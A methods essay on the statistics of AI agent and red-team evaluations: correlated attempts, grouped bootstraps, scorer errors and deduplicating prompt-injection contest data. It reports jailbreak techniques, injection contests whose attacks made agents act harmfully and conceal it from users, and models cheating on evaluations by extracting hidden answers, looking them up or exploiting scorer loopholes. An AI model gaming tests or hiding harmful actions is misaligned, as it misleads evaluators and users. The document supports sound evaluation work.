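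Milletarì and Kundu compare a Qwen model's performance on 104 banking support tasks before and after further training. Its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, with standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points, and they report a standard error of only 1.2 points for the 14.5-point gain. If each task had 20 attempts, as in the original benchmark, chance within tasks would by itself produce a standard error of about 1.2 points. The reported figure therefore seems to measure uncertainty about the gain on these 104 tasks only. The trained model did worse on 28 of them, so its advantage on new tasks is less certain.

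An evaluator can also work out in advance whether a comparison is worth running. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) calculates the smallest true difference that a design has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% significance level. With many tasks, that difference is about 2.8 times the standard error of the measured difference. If the standard error is 1.2 points, the smallest difference detectable at this standard is about 3.4 points.

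### The effective number of attempts

The effective number of attempts expresses the same loss of precision as a count. For *n* attempts at one task, it is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), and for a benchmark the evaluator multiplies this by the number of tasks. If ρ is 0.5, ten attempts at a task are equivalent to 10/5.5 ≈ 1.8 independent ones, so 50 tasks with ten attempts each provide as much information about tasks in general as 91 independent attempts.

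Bay and Yearick give the example of 256 attempts per problem with a correlation ρ of about 0.5. The effective sample size per problem cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2. The first attempt contributes 1, the second adds 0.33, and all attempts after the tenth together add less than 0.2. An evaluator who treated the 256 attempts as independent would report a confidence interval about 11 times too narrow.

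This ceiling applies only to estimates of the average over tasks in general. When estimating a single task's *p*, every attempt at that task counts in full if the attempts are independent given *p*.

For a fixed number of attempts, one attempt at each of as many tasks as possible gives the most precise average. Mustahsan and colleagues make the same recommendation, and point out that once an evaluator has used every available task, more attempts are the only way left to improve precision. But new tasks often cost money to write and check. If preparing a task costs *T* and one attempt costs *A*, minimizing the variance for a fixed budget gives

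best number of attempts per task = √[(*T*/*A*) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

For a task that costs $400 to prepare and $25 per attempt, this is √16, or four attempts, when the correlation ρ is 0.5, and two attempts when ρ is 0.8.

Lowering the temperature doesn't replace adding more tasks. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At normal temperature, a single answer has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from randomness in the model's answers. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it now comes from differences between questions, so repeating the questions can't reduce it.

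### Estimating the correlation from a log

Evaluators can estimate ρ from any log with at least two attempts per task. Bay and Yearick use a method from the analysis of variance, and the method takes four steps when every task has *n* attempts.

1. For each task, calculate the success rate *q* = *c*/*n* and the quantity *n* × *q*(1 − *q*)/(*n* − 1). The average of this quantity over tasks, *W*, estimates the variance due to chance.
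2. Calculate *V*, the variance of the success rates across tasks, dividing by *m* − 1.
3. Subtract the part of *V* that chance alone would produce: *B* = *V* − *W*/*n*.
4. The estimate of ρ is *B*/(*B* + *W*).

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at each of five tasks and succeeds 0, 0, 1, 3 and 4 times. Then *W* is 0.100, *V* is 0.206 and *B* is 0.206 − 0.025 = 0.181, so the estimate is 0.181/0.281, or 0.64. A real estimate needs many more tasks. If the result is negative, which can happen by chance, Bay and Yearick set it to zero.

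The subtraction in the third step is easy to forget, and Mustahsan and colleagues omit it from their printed formula for the variance between tasks. If every task had the same success probability, ρ would be 0, but an estimate without the subtraction would be about 1/(*n* + 1). The error is only 0.015 for their usual 64 attempts, but it is 0.11 for the eight attempts they gave one expensive agent and would be 0.25 for three.

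### Measured correlations

Bay and Yearick applied the method to logs of two Llama 3 models making 10,000 attempts at each problem in two sets of math problems. The correlations were 0.41, 0.47, 0.48 and 0.61. The attempts were independent draws, so these figures measure only how much the problems differ in difficulty for each model. They are not very precise; the 95% interval for the 0.41 correlation, for example, runs from 0.24 to 0.54.

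For dependence within a problem, Bay and Yearick used the five sessions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct described earlier, and the correlation came out at about 0.0007. The two kinds of correlation combine as

ρ = ρ(difficulty) + [1 − ρ(difficulty)] × ρ(within a task).

The figure of 0.0007 is good evidence that attempts are nearly independent when only the random seed changes between them. It is weak evidence about agents or attackers, because the model answered math problems in a single reply. It had no tools, files or memory through which one attempt could affect another, and nobody chose the next prompt after seeing the last answer. Attempts within a task could be much more correlated if an agent keeps its notes between attempts or an attacker reuses one idea.

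Published figures for agents don't show which source is larger, because they combine both. Mustahsan and colleagues found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several documents. The ShellBench results imply a correlation of 0.63 for GPT-6 Astra. These values are similar to those for math problems, which is consistent with difficulty being the main source but doesn't prove it.

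An evaluator can measure the correlation between attempts in the same session by running several sessions at each task, with several attempts in each, then applying the four steps to one task at a time, with sessions in place of tasks. This is worth doing before making a precise claim about any single task. With a correlation of 0.1 within the task, 100 attempts in one session would have an effective number of only 9. Even a correlation of 0.0007 would matter in a very long session, where 10,000 attempts would have an effective number of about 1,250.

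### The grouped bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times and recalculating the result. In a grouped bootstrap, the evaluator resamples whole tasks and keeps all the attempts at each task together:

1. Calculate the score of interest, such as the success rate or the counting estimate of pass@k, for each of the *m* tasks.
2. Draw *m* tasks at random with replacement, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all.
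3. Average the scores of the drawn tasks, counting a task twice if it appears twice.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Sort the averages. The values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% are the ends of a 95% confidence interval.

To compare two agents, the evaluator uses the difference between their scores on each task as the score in step 1. If tasks come in related sets, the evaluator draws whole sets instead of single tasks.

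*Bank-World* used 20,000 such resamples, keeping each task's eight attempts together. On its 25 single-turn tasks, Opus passed 84 of 200 attempts, or 42.0%, with an interval from 26.5% to 58.0%. Treating the 200 attempts as independent would have given an interval from roughly 35% to 49%. The wider interval is what about 38 independent attempts would give.

Resampling too few levels of a benchmark can produce confidence intervals that miss the true average far too often. D'Oro and colleagues simulated a benchmark with four levels: apps, scenarios (types of task) within each app, configurations of each scenario, and repeated attempts at each configuration. Their 95% intervals contained the true average 17% of the time when they resampled only attempts, 56% when they also resampled configurations, and 95% when they resampled scenarios as well. They did not resample apps, so even the last interval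 applies only to the 15 apps in their benchmark.

Their full method also resamples attempts, which is mostly harmless for an average success rate based on many attempts. With few attempts, it makes the interval somewhat too wide because each task's observed rate already includes chance variation between attempts. The problem is worse for pass@k because drawing attempts with replacement duplicates some failures and brings back the bias of the naive formula. For a task with 2 successes in 10 attempts, the resampled estimates of pass@5 would average 67.2% instead of 77.8%. When the score is pass@k or pass^k, each task's attempts should therefore be kept together rather than resampled.

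A grouped bootstrap needs a reasonable number of tasks, because a small sample may miss much of the variation between tasks and resampling can't recover it. It also doesn't work if every attempt failed, because every resample then averages zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. If ten attempts at each of 50 randomly chosen tasks all fail, the evaluator can still say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5.9% of similar tasks would produce at least one success in ten attempts.

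### When copies can exploit the correction

Correcting for similarity is safe when an evaluator does it once, after the attempts are complete, but risky when the correction helps decide during a search whether to accept a result. Gençay considered using it this way in the trading-strategy search described earlier, where the acceptance threshold rises with the number of candidates tested. Using the effective number of candidates instead seems natural because many of them resemble one another.

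But a search could then lower its own threshold by adding near-copies. Suppose it has tested 50 independent candidates and adds 50 copies of one of them. The average correlation between pairs rises from 0 to 0.26, and the effective number of candidates falls from 50 to 3.8. By luck alone, the best of 50 independent scores should lie about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, but the best of four only about 1.0. A mediocre candidate that the search would have rejected now passes, although the copies added no evidence in its favor. The narrower spread of scores, described earlier, can lower the threshold further.

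Gençay therefore used the actual number of candidates during the search and calculated the effective number only afterward. For searches of about a hundred candidates, the effective number was between 10 and 32. Using the actual number makes the threshold stricter than necessary when candidates are similar, but it also means that adding copies raises this part of the threshold instead of lowering it. The same precaution applies to a red-team exercise that adjusts its criteria as attacks accumulate, especially if whoever writes the attacks benefits from a particular result.

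## Imperfect scorers and the choice of a best attempt

The pass@k calculations so far assume that someone can recognize a success. Real scorers sometimes mark a failed attempt as a success or a successful one as a failure, and these errors can dominate the result when there are many attempts.

### Finding a correct attempt and selecting it

A system that makes 256 attempts but must return a single answer needs a way to choose one. Bay and Yearick measured how often that choice can miss a correct answer, using the Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct attempts described earlier. At least one attempt was correct for 88% of the 500 math problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%. A system that chose by vote would therefore return a wrong answer on nearly half of the problems it had solved at least once.

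That model is very small, and the gap is narrower for stronger models. On a set of school math problems with up to 10,000 attempts each, two larger Llama models found a correct answer to nearly every problem. The vote was right on 87% of problems for the 8B model and 97% for the 70B model.

More attempts make a vote more stable, which helps only if the most common answer is right. Suppose that a model gives the correct answer to a problem 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time:

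| Attempts | At least one correct | Vote correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 11 | 99.6% | 25% |
| 101 | practically 100% | 2% |

With a few attempts, the correct answer sometimes wins by luck. As the number of attempts grows, the observed shares approach 40% and 60%, so the wrong answer almost always wins.

A correct answer can win without a majority if the wrong answers differ from one another. In Bay and Yearick's data, the small model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of problems. The rest of the 45% came from problems where the errors were scattered. Near-identical attempts therefore especially harm voting when they repeat one mistake. Bay and Yearick propose testing whether more varied attempts would improve the vote, but have not run that experiment.

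An agent can often check its work instead of voting. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) studied automatic checks written without access to the correct outcomes. Newly written checks were far too strict, passing 6% to 64% of GPT-5.5's tasks, depending on the task set, when the agent had completed 66% to 90%. After calibration, an agent that retried tasks and kept the attempt these checks rated best came within 0.3 to 4.6 percentage points of always choosing the best attempt. Selecting among attempts can therefore work well for agents, but only with a tested scorer.

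### Errors in a measured success rate

Two numbers describe a scorer's accuracy. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it passes, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it passes. If *s* is the true success rate of single attempts, then on average

measured rate = TPR × *s* + FPR × (1 − *s*).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a scorer can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the scorer correctly classifies 80% of each system's responses. Yet the measured success rate is 60% for one system and 46% for the other.

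These figures imply that the scorer passes 90% of successes and 30% of failures for the first system, which gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60. For the second system, it passes 76% of successes and 16% of failures, which gives 0.46. An evaluator who knows both error rates can recover the true rate:

*s* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the first system, this is (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5. Evaluators have to estimate the error rates from hand-labeled responses, separately for each system and type of attack.

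False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If an agent misbehaves in 0.1% of uses and the scorer flags 90% of those cases and 1% of harmless ones, the measured rate is 1.1%, and about 92% of the flagged cases are harmless.

Scorers make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that two scorers often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. The type of attack can have an even larger effect. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. A scorer that looked only for refusal phrases put the attack's success rate at 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks. A language model that rated how specific and convincing the answers were put it at 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 responses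 from one of the three target models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

### How errors accumulate over many attempts

Suppose that every attempt at a task fails and that the scorer's errors are independent. The chance of at least one false success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − FPR)^*k*.

With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent scoring errors, the chance of at least one false positive is 39% after 50 failed attempts and 63% after 100. A benchmark of only impossible tasks would therefore have a measured pass@100 of 63%.

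A scorer's false-positive rate would have to be about 0.05% or less to keep the chance of a false success in 100 attempts below 5%. To show with 95% confidence that a scorer is this accurate, it would have to score about 5,800 known failures without an error. Checking every apparent success by hand is usually much less work.

False negatives do less damage to pass@k, because another successful attempt may still pass, but they are the main problem for pass^k. If an agent never fails but the scorer wrongly fails 1% of its attempts, its measured pass^100 is only 37%. Such errors occur even in carefully built benchmarks. Experts who reviewed agents' failures on *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, found that nine of 168 runs had failed only because of scoring errors.

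A scorer tends to make the same mistake on near-identical outputs, which lowers the chance of at least one false success. If a scorer wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, that chance is 63% across 100 failed attempts. If all 100 produce the same output, a consistent scorer passes all of them or none, and the chance is 1%. If the attempts form ten groups of identical outputs, it is about 10%.

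The expected number of false successes is the same in all three cases. On 100 impossible tasks with 100 attempts each, independent errors would produce about 100 false successes spread over 63 tasks. If the outputs for each task were identical, an average of one task would have false successes, and the agent would seem to succeed on all 100 attempts at it. Shared errors therefore inflate pass@k less, but they are harder to notice because repeating the attempt with the same scorer would appear to confirm the result.

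CAISI found errors of this kind when it reviewed its own evaluation logs in 2025. On CVE-Bench, agents must exploit a specific known software flaw, but the scorer checks only whether the target server shows the expected effect. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. It instead sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the scorer counted this as a success. Several models used the same loopholes on the same tasks, so an average false-positive rate can hide a few tasks where the scorer is nearly always wrong.

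Repeating a task until the scorer passes an attempt doesn't make that attempt more trustworthy. For a task with success probability *p* and independent attempts, the share of passed attempts that are real successes is

TPR × *p* / [TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)],

which does not depend on *k*. If a scorer passes every success and 1% of failures, this share is 92% when *p* is 10% and 9% when *p* is 0.1%. On a varied set of tasks, the successes that arrive only after many attempts come mostly from hard tasks, so more of them are false.

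Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on programming problems. They selected programs with a benchmark's standard tests, then checked the selected programs with a much larger set. Weaker models had more false successes among the programs that passed the standard tests, largely because some problems had poor tests. When false successes carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if the attempts themselves were free. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that the gap between automatic and manual scores persisted as the number of attempts grew, and that false successes were more common on harder benchmarks.

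Graded scores have the same weakness, because part of the highest-scoring attempt's lead often comes from scoring error. If scores are normally distributed and such errors account for half of their variance, the errors also account for half of that attempt's expected lead over the mean score.

### Does a successful attack work again?

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, ask why jailbreaks with high published success rates often fail when tried again. They tested four automated attacks on five open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The scorers were two versions of Llama Guard, a model that classifies responses as harmful or safe. They counted an attack on a request as successful only if the scorer returned a verdict of harmful *k* times in a row.

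Raising *k* from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and scorer. For PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. The stricter rule did not change the ranking of the attacks.

This drop reflects the scorer more than the attacks. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the scorer's temperature to 0, so that its verdicts no longer varied, ten verdicts gave exactly the same success rate as one. This suggests that the target model did not write a new response for each verdict, because some of those responses would probably have been safe.

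The paper treats the single-verdict rate as inflated, but requiring ten harmful verdicts can exclude real successes. A scorer that recognizes a harmful response 90% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time. For an attack called Crescendo, the success rate under the ten-verdict rule was 86% at a scorer temperature of 0 and 32% at 1.0. Taking the majority of several verdicts would reduce random errors in both directions. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the randomness but not the errors a scorer makes consistently.

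Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether attacks succeed when repeated. The attack software submitted each prompt to the target model ten times and kept it only if the scorer flagged all ten responses. This raised the later ten-verdict success rate by 12 to 30 points compared with keeping prompts after one harmful response. The stricter rule therefore selects more dependable prompts, although some of the gain may come from excluding borderline responses on which the scorer's verdicts vary.

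All of these numbers are uncertain. The paper mentions 10 prompts when discussing its results but 1,000 when explaining its confidence intervals. If there were 10, each tested with five random seeds, a 12-point drop would be only six of 50 runs.

Even with a perfect scorer, a prompt may succeed by luck. If 100 prompts each have a 2% chance of success, about two will succeed, and each of those still has only a 2% chance of working the next time. A failed repeat shows that an attacker could not have relied on that prompt, but the original success still counts, because one success may be all the attacker needed.

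### Letting an expert choose the best action

Human experts can also select among attempts, one action at a time. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this method, called expert best-of-n, to estimate success probabilities too small to measure by repeating whole tasks. If an agent never completed a task, they divided the task into milestones, and if the agent never passed a milestone, an expert guided it.

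At each step, the model proposed several actions, and the software sorted them by how likely the model was to produce them. The expert chose the first one that seemed likely to make progress. The further down the list that action was, the more information the expert had supplied, measured in bits. Each bit halved the estimated probability of success.

The main flaw is that even choosing the first action on the list counts as one bit. If a task has 20 easy steps and the expert accepts the first suggestion every time, the estimate is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, even though the agent might almost always succeed alone. Adding trivial steps to a task lowers the estimate without making the task harder, so no formula can convert bits into correct probabilities for every task.

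Researchers later compared the method's estimates with success rates from 100 complete runs at each of ten tasks, and found that the estimates did not track the probability of success. The method estimated 0.8% for a task that agents completed in 1% of runs, but 0.0% for one they completed in 20%. The researchers proposed that the expert instead record the share of suggested actions at each step that would make progress. This gave an estimate of 29.8% for a task with a true rate of 30%, but only 8.2% for the task with a true rate of 20%.

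Expert selection measures what an agent and an expert can do together. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the agent proposes a good action half of the time at each. Alone, it completes all 20 about once in a million tries. If an expert picks the best of ten independent suggestions at every step, the pair succeeds 98% of the time. That result is useful evidence of what a skilled attacker could do with the agent, but weak evidence of what the agent can do alone.

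The milestone estimates have weaknesses too. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a task on which two early Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues had calculated an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task. The later paper warns that a model may be able to reach the goal without passing the milestones, and that failures may share a hidden cause. If one broken tool had caused all 40 of a model's failures, multiplying the milestone probabilities would have counted a single fault as 40 separate pieces of evidence.

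### Successes by shortcut

Some attempts meet the scorer's criteria without showing the ability the task was meant to test. How evaluators treat these attempts can determine the result, as METR (2026) found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

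| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several informative long tasks, so it was not neutral. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

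AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating tried to cheat in some of AISI's hacking tasks. Asking the models afterward was unreliable, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results.

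Reading every transcript is often impractical, so CAISI has language models check them against a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark. The models can also flag unintended solutions that aren't on the list, and people then verify the successful cases. This review found that GPT-5 had looked up online the answers to some hacking challenges.

CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating. If two of 100 winning attempts involved cheating, a reviewer who read ten at random would miss both 81% of the time.

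### Checking the winning attempts

An evaluator can check for all of these problems in four steps:

1. Rescore every winning attempt with a scorer that did not help to select it, preferably a person or a different model. If two scorers each pass 1% of failures and their errors are independent, the chance that both pass the same failed attempt at least once in 100 is 1%, instead of 63% for one scorer. If they share a blind spot, the second adds little. Rescoring a random sample of failures can reveal successes that the first scorer missed.
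2. Rerun it from a clean start. For an attack, this means sending the same prompt again, perhaps 20 times. For an agent, it means repeating the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment. The original success should not count toward the rerun rate, because the evaluator chose the attempt for having succeeded. A lack of repeat successes is weak evidence of an error, since an attack that works 5% of the time will fail 20 times in a row 36% of the time.
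3. Read the transcript for shortcuts, such as looked-up answers, access to the scorer's files or a result produced by some means other than the intended one. Some failures need reading as well, because they may be refusals, which made up 10% of one agent's attempts in AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*.
4. Report confirmed and unconfirmed successes separately. Suppose an agent makes up to 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks and seems to succeed at least once on 20 of them. If the checks confirm a success on 12 tasks, reject every apparent success on five and leave three undecided, the confirmed pass@20 is 24%, or 30% if the undecided tasks count.

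If the evaluator stopped each task at the first apparent success, the five tasks with rejected successes have not yet had their full 20 attempts. The evaluator has to run the remaining attempts before counting those tasks as failures.

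## Red-team campaigns with many similar attacks

In an open red-team campaign, people or automated attackers choose which attacks to submit, and a few strategies can make up most of the attempts. The success rate then depends on whether the evaluator averages over attempts, participants or strategies, even if every successful attack has been confirmed.

### Why attacks pile up

Changing a few words of an attack that already works takes far less effort than inventing a new one, so an attacker who finds a working text has good reason to try it on every other model and goal before looking for another idea. Participants also know many of the same published techniques, so they may arrive at similar attacks without copying one another. Automated attackers can also produce many similar attacks. Shade, a tool from the AI security company Gray Swan, improves partly through reinforcement learning,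 which increases how often it uses the kinds of attack that have already succeeded.

Prizes can also encourage participants to submit many similar attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan held from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 scenarios, such as a medical clerk with access to patient records. An automated scorer judged the attacks, and experts reviewed appeals. Part of the $171,800 in prizes depended on a participant's total number of successes, which made it profitable to reuse a working attack. One attack, with only the harmful request changed, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama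 3.3 70B.

About 3.4% of all attempts in that contest succeeded, but the paper's overall success rate is 12.7%. That rate is the number of successes divided by the number of user sessions, and one session could probably contain several attempts.

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, whose first results were published in March 2026, tested only attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants, competing for $40,000 in prizes, made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for scoring. They submitted 67,634 attacks,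 of which 8,648 succeeded, a success rate of 12.8% of submissions or 3.2% of all attempts.

The organizers hid the models' names and randomized which model each participant saw first. This helped spread participants across the models, most of which drew between 130 and 160 people, but it did not spread attempts across strategies. A small number of people contributed much of the data. When Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks by wording, they found five groups that each worked in at least three scenarios. The largest contained 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one person, which together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Three other groups also came from one person each, and nine people contributed to the fifth.

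In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) report that the number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. They see no sign of a plateau and conclude that more effort always produced more successes. This is true of the count, but repeating one working attack would produce the same straight line. They suggest that the count rose faster for some models after participants found an effective strategy and reused it. A plot of how many different scenarios or strategies had produced a success would be better evidence of whether participants were still finding new weaknesses.

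### Removing duplicates

The Arena's organizers removed exact duplicates by computing a hash, a short code derived from an attack's text, and keeping one attack per hash for each model and scenario. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so near-identical attacks stayed in the data. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have made many attempts with a single strategy, which would bias the strategies' success rates. They left these attempts in, writing that "it's unclear what is the right way of deduplicating for such cases".

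Capping the number of attacks per target keeps an easy target from dominating a benchmark, but the attacks that are kept could still all be versions of one idea. When the organizers built a benchmark from the Arena's successful attacks, they took at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. The limit for the 2025 contest was five.

It is usually better to keep every attempt, choose weights that suit the question, and calculate the uncertainty by group. Deleting all near-duplicates would discard evidence of how reliably a strategy works.

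The Arena's published uncertainty shows why the grouping matters. In scenarios where agents used tools, the success rate was 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. About 90,000 independent attempts would give an interval that narrow. If 464 people had contributed equally to those attempts, each would have made about 194. A correlation of 0.01 between attempts by the same person would then make the correct interval 1.7 times as wide, and a correlation of 0.05 would make it 3.3 times as wide. Unequal contributions would widen it further.

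### Weighting by attempt or by strategy

Suppose a campaign against one agent produces 1,000 attempts. One strategy accounts for 900 of them, and 90 of those (10%) succeed. The remaining 100 attempts are spread evenly over ten other strategies, and only one of these attempts succeeds.

| Calculation | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 91 successes in 1,000 attempts | 9.1% | What share of the attempts in this campaign worked? |
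| Average of the 11 strategies' success rates: (10% + 10% + 9 × 0%) / 11 | 1.8% | How often would an attempt work if the attacker picked one of these strategies at random? |
| 2 of 11 strategies with at least one success | 18% | How many of the strategies worked at all in this campaign? |

The 9.1% is a good forecast for later attackers only if they also favor the popular strategy. They might do so if the strategy is widely known. But if it was popular because of the contest's prizes, or because one participant automated it, the forecast has little value outside the contest.

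The 1.8% average does not depend on how often participants repeated the popular strategy, but it can depend heavily on a single attempt. If the one success among the ten less popular strategies had been a failure, the average would have fallen to 0.9% and the share of strategies that worked would have fallen to 9%. The success rate by attempt would have changed only from 9.1% to 9.0%.

The 18% also combines strategies that were tried very different numbers of times. A strategy that works 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, so some of the nine strategies without a success may be as good as the popular one. It is fairer to compare every strategy over ten attempts. The counting formula for pass@k gives the popular strategy a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The other strategies had exactly ten attempts each, so one scores 100% and nine score zero,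 and the average across all eleven is 15%.

For an attacker who already knows which strategy works best, the relevant success rate is the popular strategy's 10% per attempt, which gives about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. None of the figures above describes this case. If the popular strategy's variants are independent, its 900 attempts give a 95% interval from about 8% to 12% for the per-attempt rate. The strategy with one success in ten attempts has the same observed rate, but its interval runs from 2% to 40%.

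A security team deciding what to fix needs the results for each strategy, because a single average could hide that one fix would stop 90 of the 91 successful attacks. After testing 15 closed models, Cisco recommended publishing results for each strategy, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that five families of strategy drove most of the outcomes when attackers could continue a conversation, and that models' results differed widely within each family.

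Estimating a success rate for each strategy takes more data than estimating an overall rate. Cisco sent 6,986 prompts across 1,456 of these longer conversations, and each conversation is one attempt. That is about 97 attempts per model, or about 19 for each combination of model and strategy family if Cisco divided them evenly. A success rate near 50% would then have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

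### Grouping by participant, wording or strategy

An evaluator who wants to weight attacks by group has to decide which attacks belong together. The usual methods can group the attacks in the same campaign differently.

| Grouping | Advantage | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Needs only a reliable record of who submitted what | Separates people who use the same strategy and combines one person's different strategies |
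| Text similarity | Fast, and applies the same rule to every attack | Responds to wording, which may differ when the strategy is the same |
| Human-labeled strategy | Closest to what the evaluator wants to know | Slow, and depends on how finely people divide strategies |

In the example, suppose that 30 people each made 30 attempts with the popular strategy and succeeded 10% of the time, and that ten other people each tried a different one of the other ten strategies. The average success rate over the 40 participants is 7.8%, close to the 9.1% rate over all attempts, because most participants used the same strategy. If one person had made all 900 attempts with the popular strategy, the average over participants would be 1.8%. Grouping by participant therefore corrects for one person making many attempts, but not for many people using the same strategy. It also fails when one person uses several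 accounts.

Grouping by text similarity starts by converting each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording. Dziemian and colleagues linked two attacks if the similarity of their lists was above 0.8, and treated every chain of links as one group. Zou and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9. A lower threshold merges more attacks, and a chain can put two attacks in the same group even if they barely resemble each other. The method also commonly separates attacks that follow the same strategy, because, as Dziemian and colleagues point out, such attacks can look quite different. Both papers used the method to find attacks that work in many scenarios, and it suits that purpose better than counting independent ideas.

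Dziemian and colleagues used a language model to describe the strategies in every submission, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. Software sorted these into nearly 1,000 groups, another model reduced the groups to a short list, and the researchers reviewed the list by hand and settled on 27 strategies. They then labeled every attempt with the strategies it used, four on average. A success therefore counted toward several strategies, even if only one of them had made the difference. This overlap makes the strategies' success rates more similar, which may partly explain why the best of the 27 had a rate of just 4.3%, compared with 3.2% for all attempts.

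Even when labels don't overlap, the results depend on how finely strategies are divided. If a reviewer splits the popular strategy in the example into five versions with 180 attempts each, all with a 10% success rate, the average success rate over strategies rises from 1.8% to 4.0% and the share of strategies with at least one success rises from 18% to 40%, even though the attacks are the same.

Evaluators should set the rules for labeling attacks before they see which attacks succeeded, and have two people label a sample separately. They can also check whether a grouping matters by estimating the intraclass correlation within its groups. If two attacks from the same group have the same outcome no more often than two from different groups, after allowing for the scenario and model, the grouping is little help in predicting which attacks will succeed or fail together. When several groupings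 are plausible, the evaluator can run a grouped bootstrap with each one and report the widest interval.

### When every attack fails

If *n* independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success probability is the value of *p* at which such a result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

In the public challenge mentioned earlier, an assistant built on Opus 4.6 withstood 6,000 attacks, which seems to put a very low upper limit on the attack success rate. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email the assistant and try to make it reveal a secret, and about 2,000 took part (Willison, 2026, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*). The assistant had explicit rules against following instructions in emails. If these attempts were independent draws from some population of attacks, fewer than 0.05%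 of attacks from that population would work.

But many of the participants probably tried similar things. Assume, purely for illustration, that the 6,000 emails used 40 strategies, and that all copies of a strategy share one fate, so either all of them work or none do. The challenge then provided 40 independent results, and the upper limit is 7.2%. Nobody has published a count of the strategies, so the 40 is only an assumption, and the limit changes greatly with it:

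| Assumed number of independent results | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 2,000 (one per participant) | 0.15% |
| 6,000 (one per attempt) | 0.05% |

Assuming that all copies of a strategy succeed or fail together is also an extreme case. Suppose instead that each of the 40 strategies had 150 copies, and that a workable strategy succeeds on 1% of its copies. A workable strategy would fail on all 150 copies 22% of the time. The upper limit on the share of strategies that can work rises slightly, to 9.3%, because the tests would miss some of them. But the upper limit on a single attempt's chance of success falls to 0.09%, since even a workable strategy usually fails. The 6,000 failures are therefore strong evidence that people repeating these strategies would not succeed often, but weaker evidence that no similar strategy can work.

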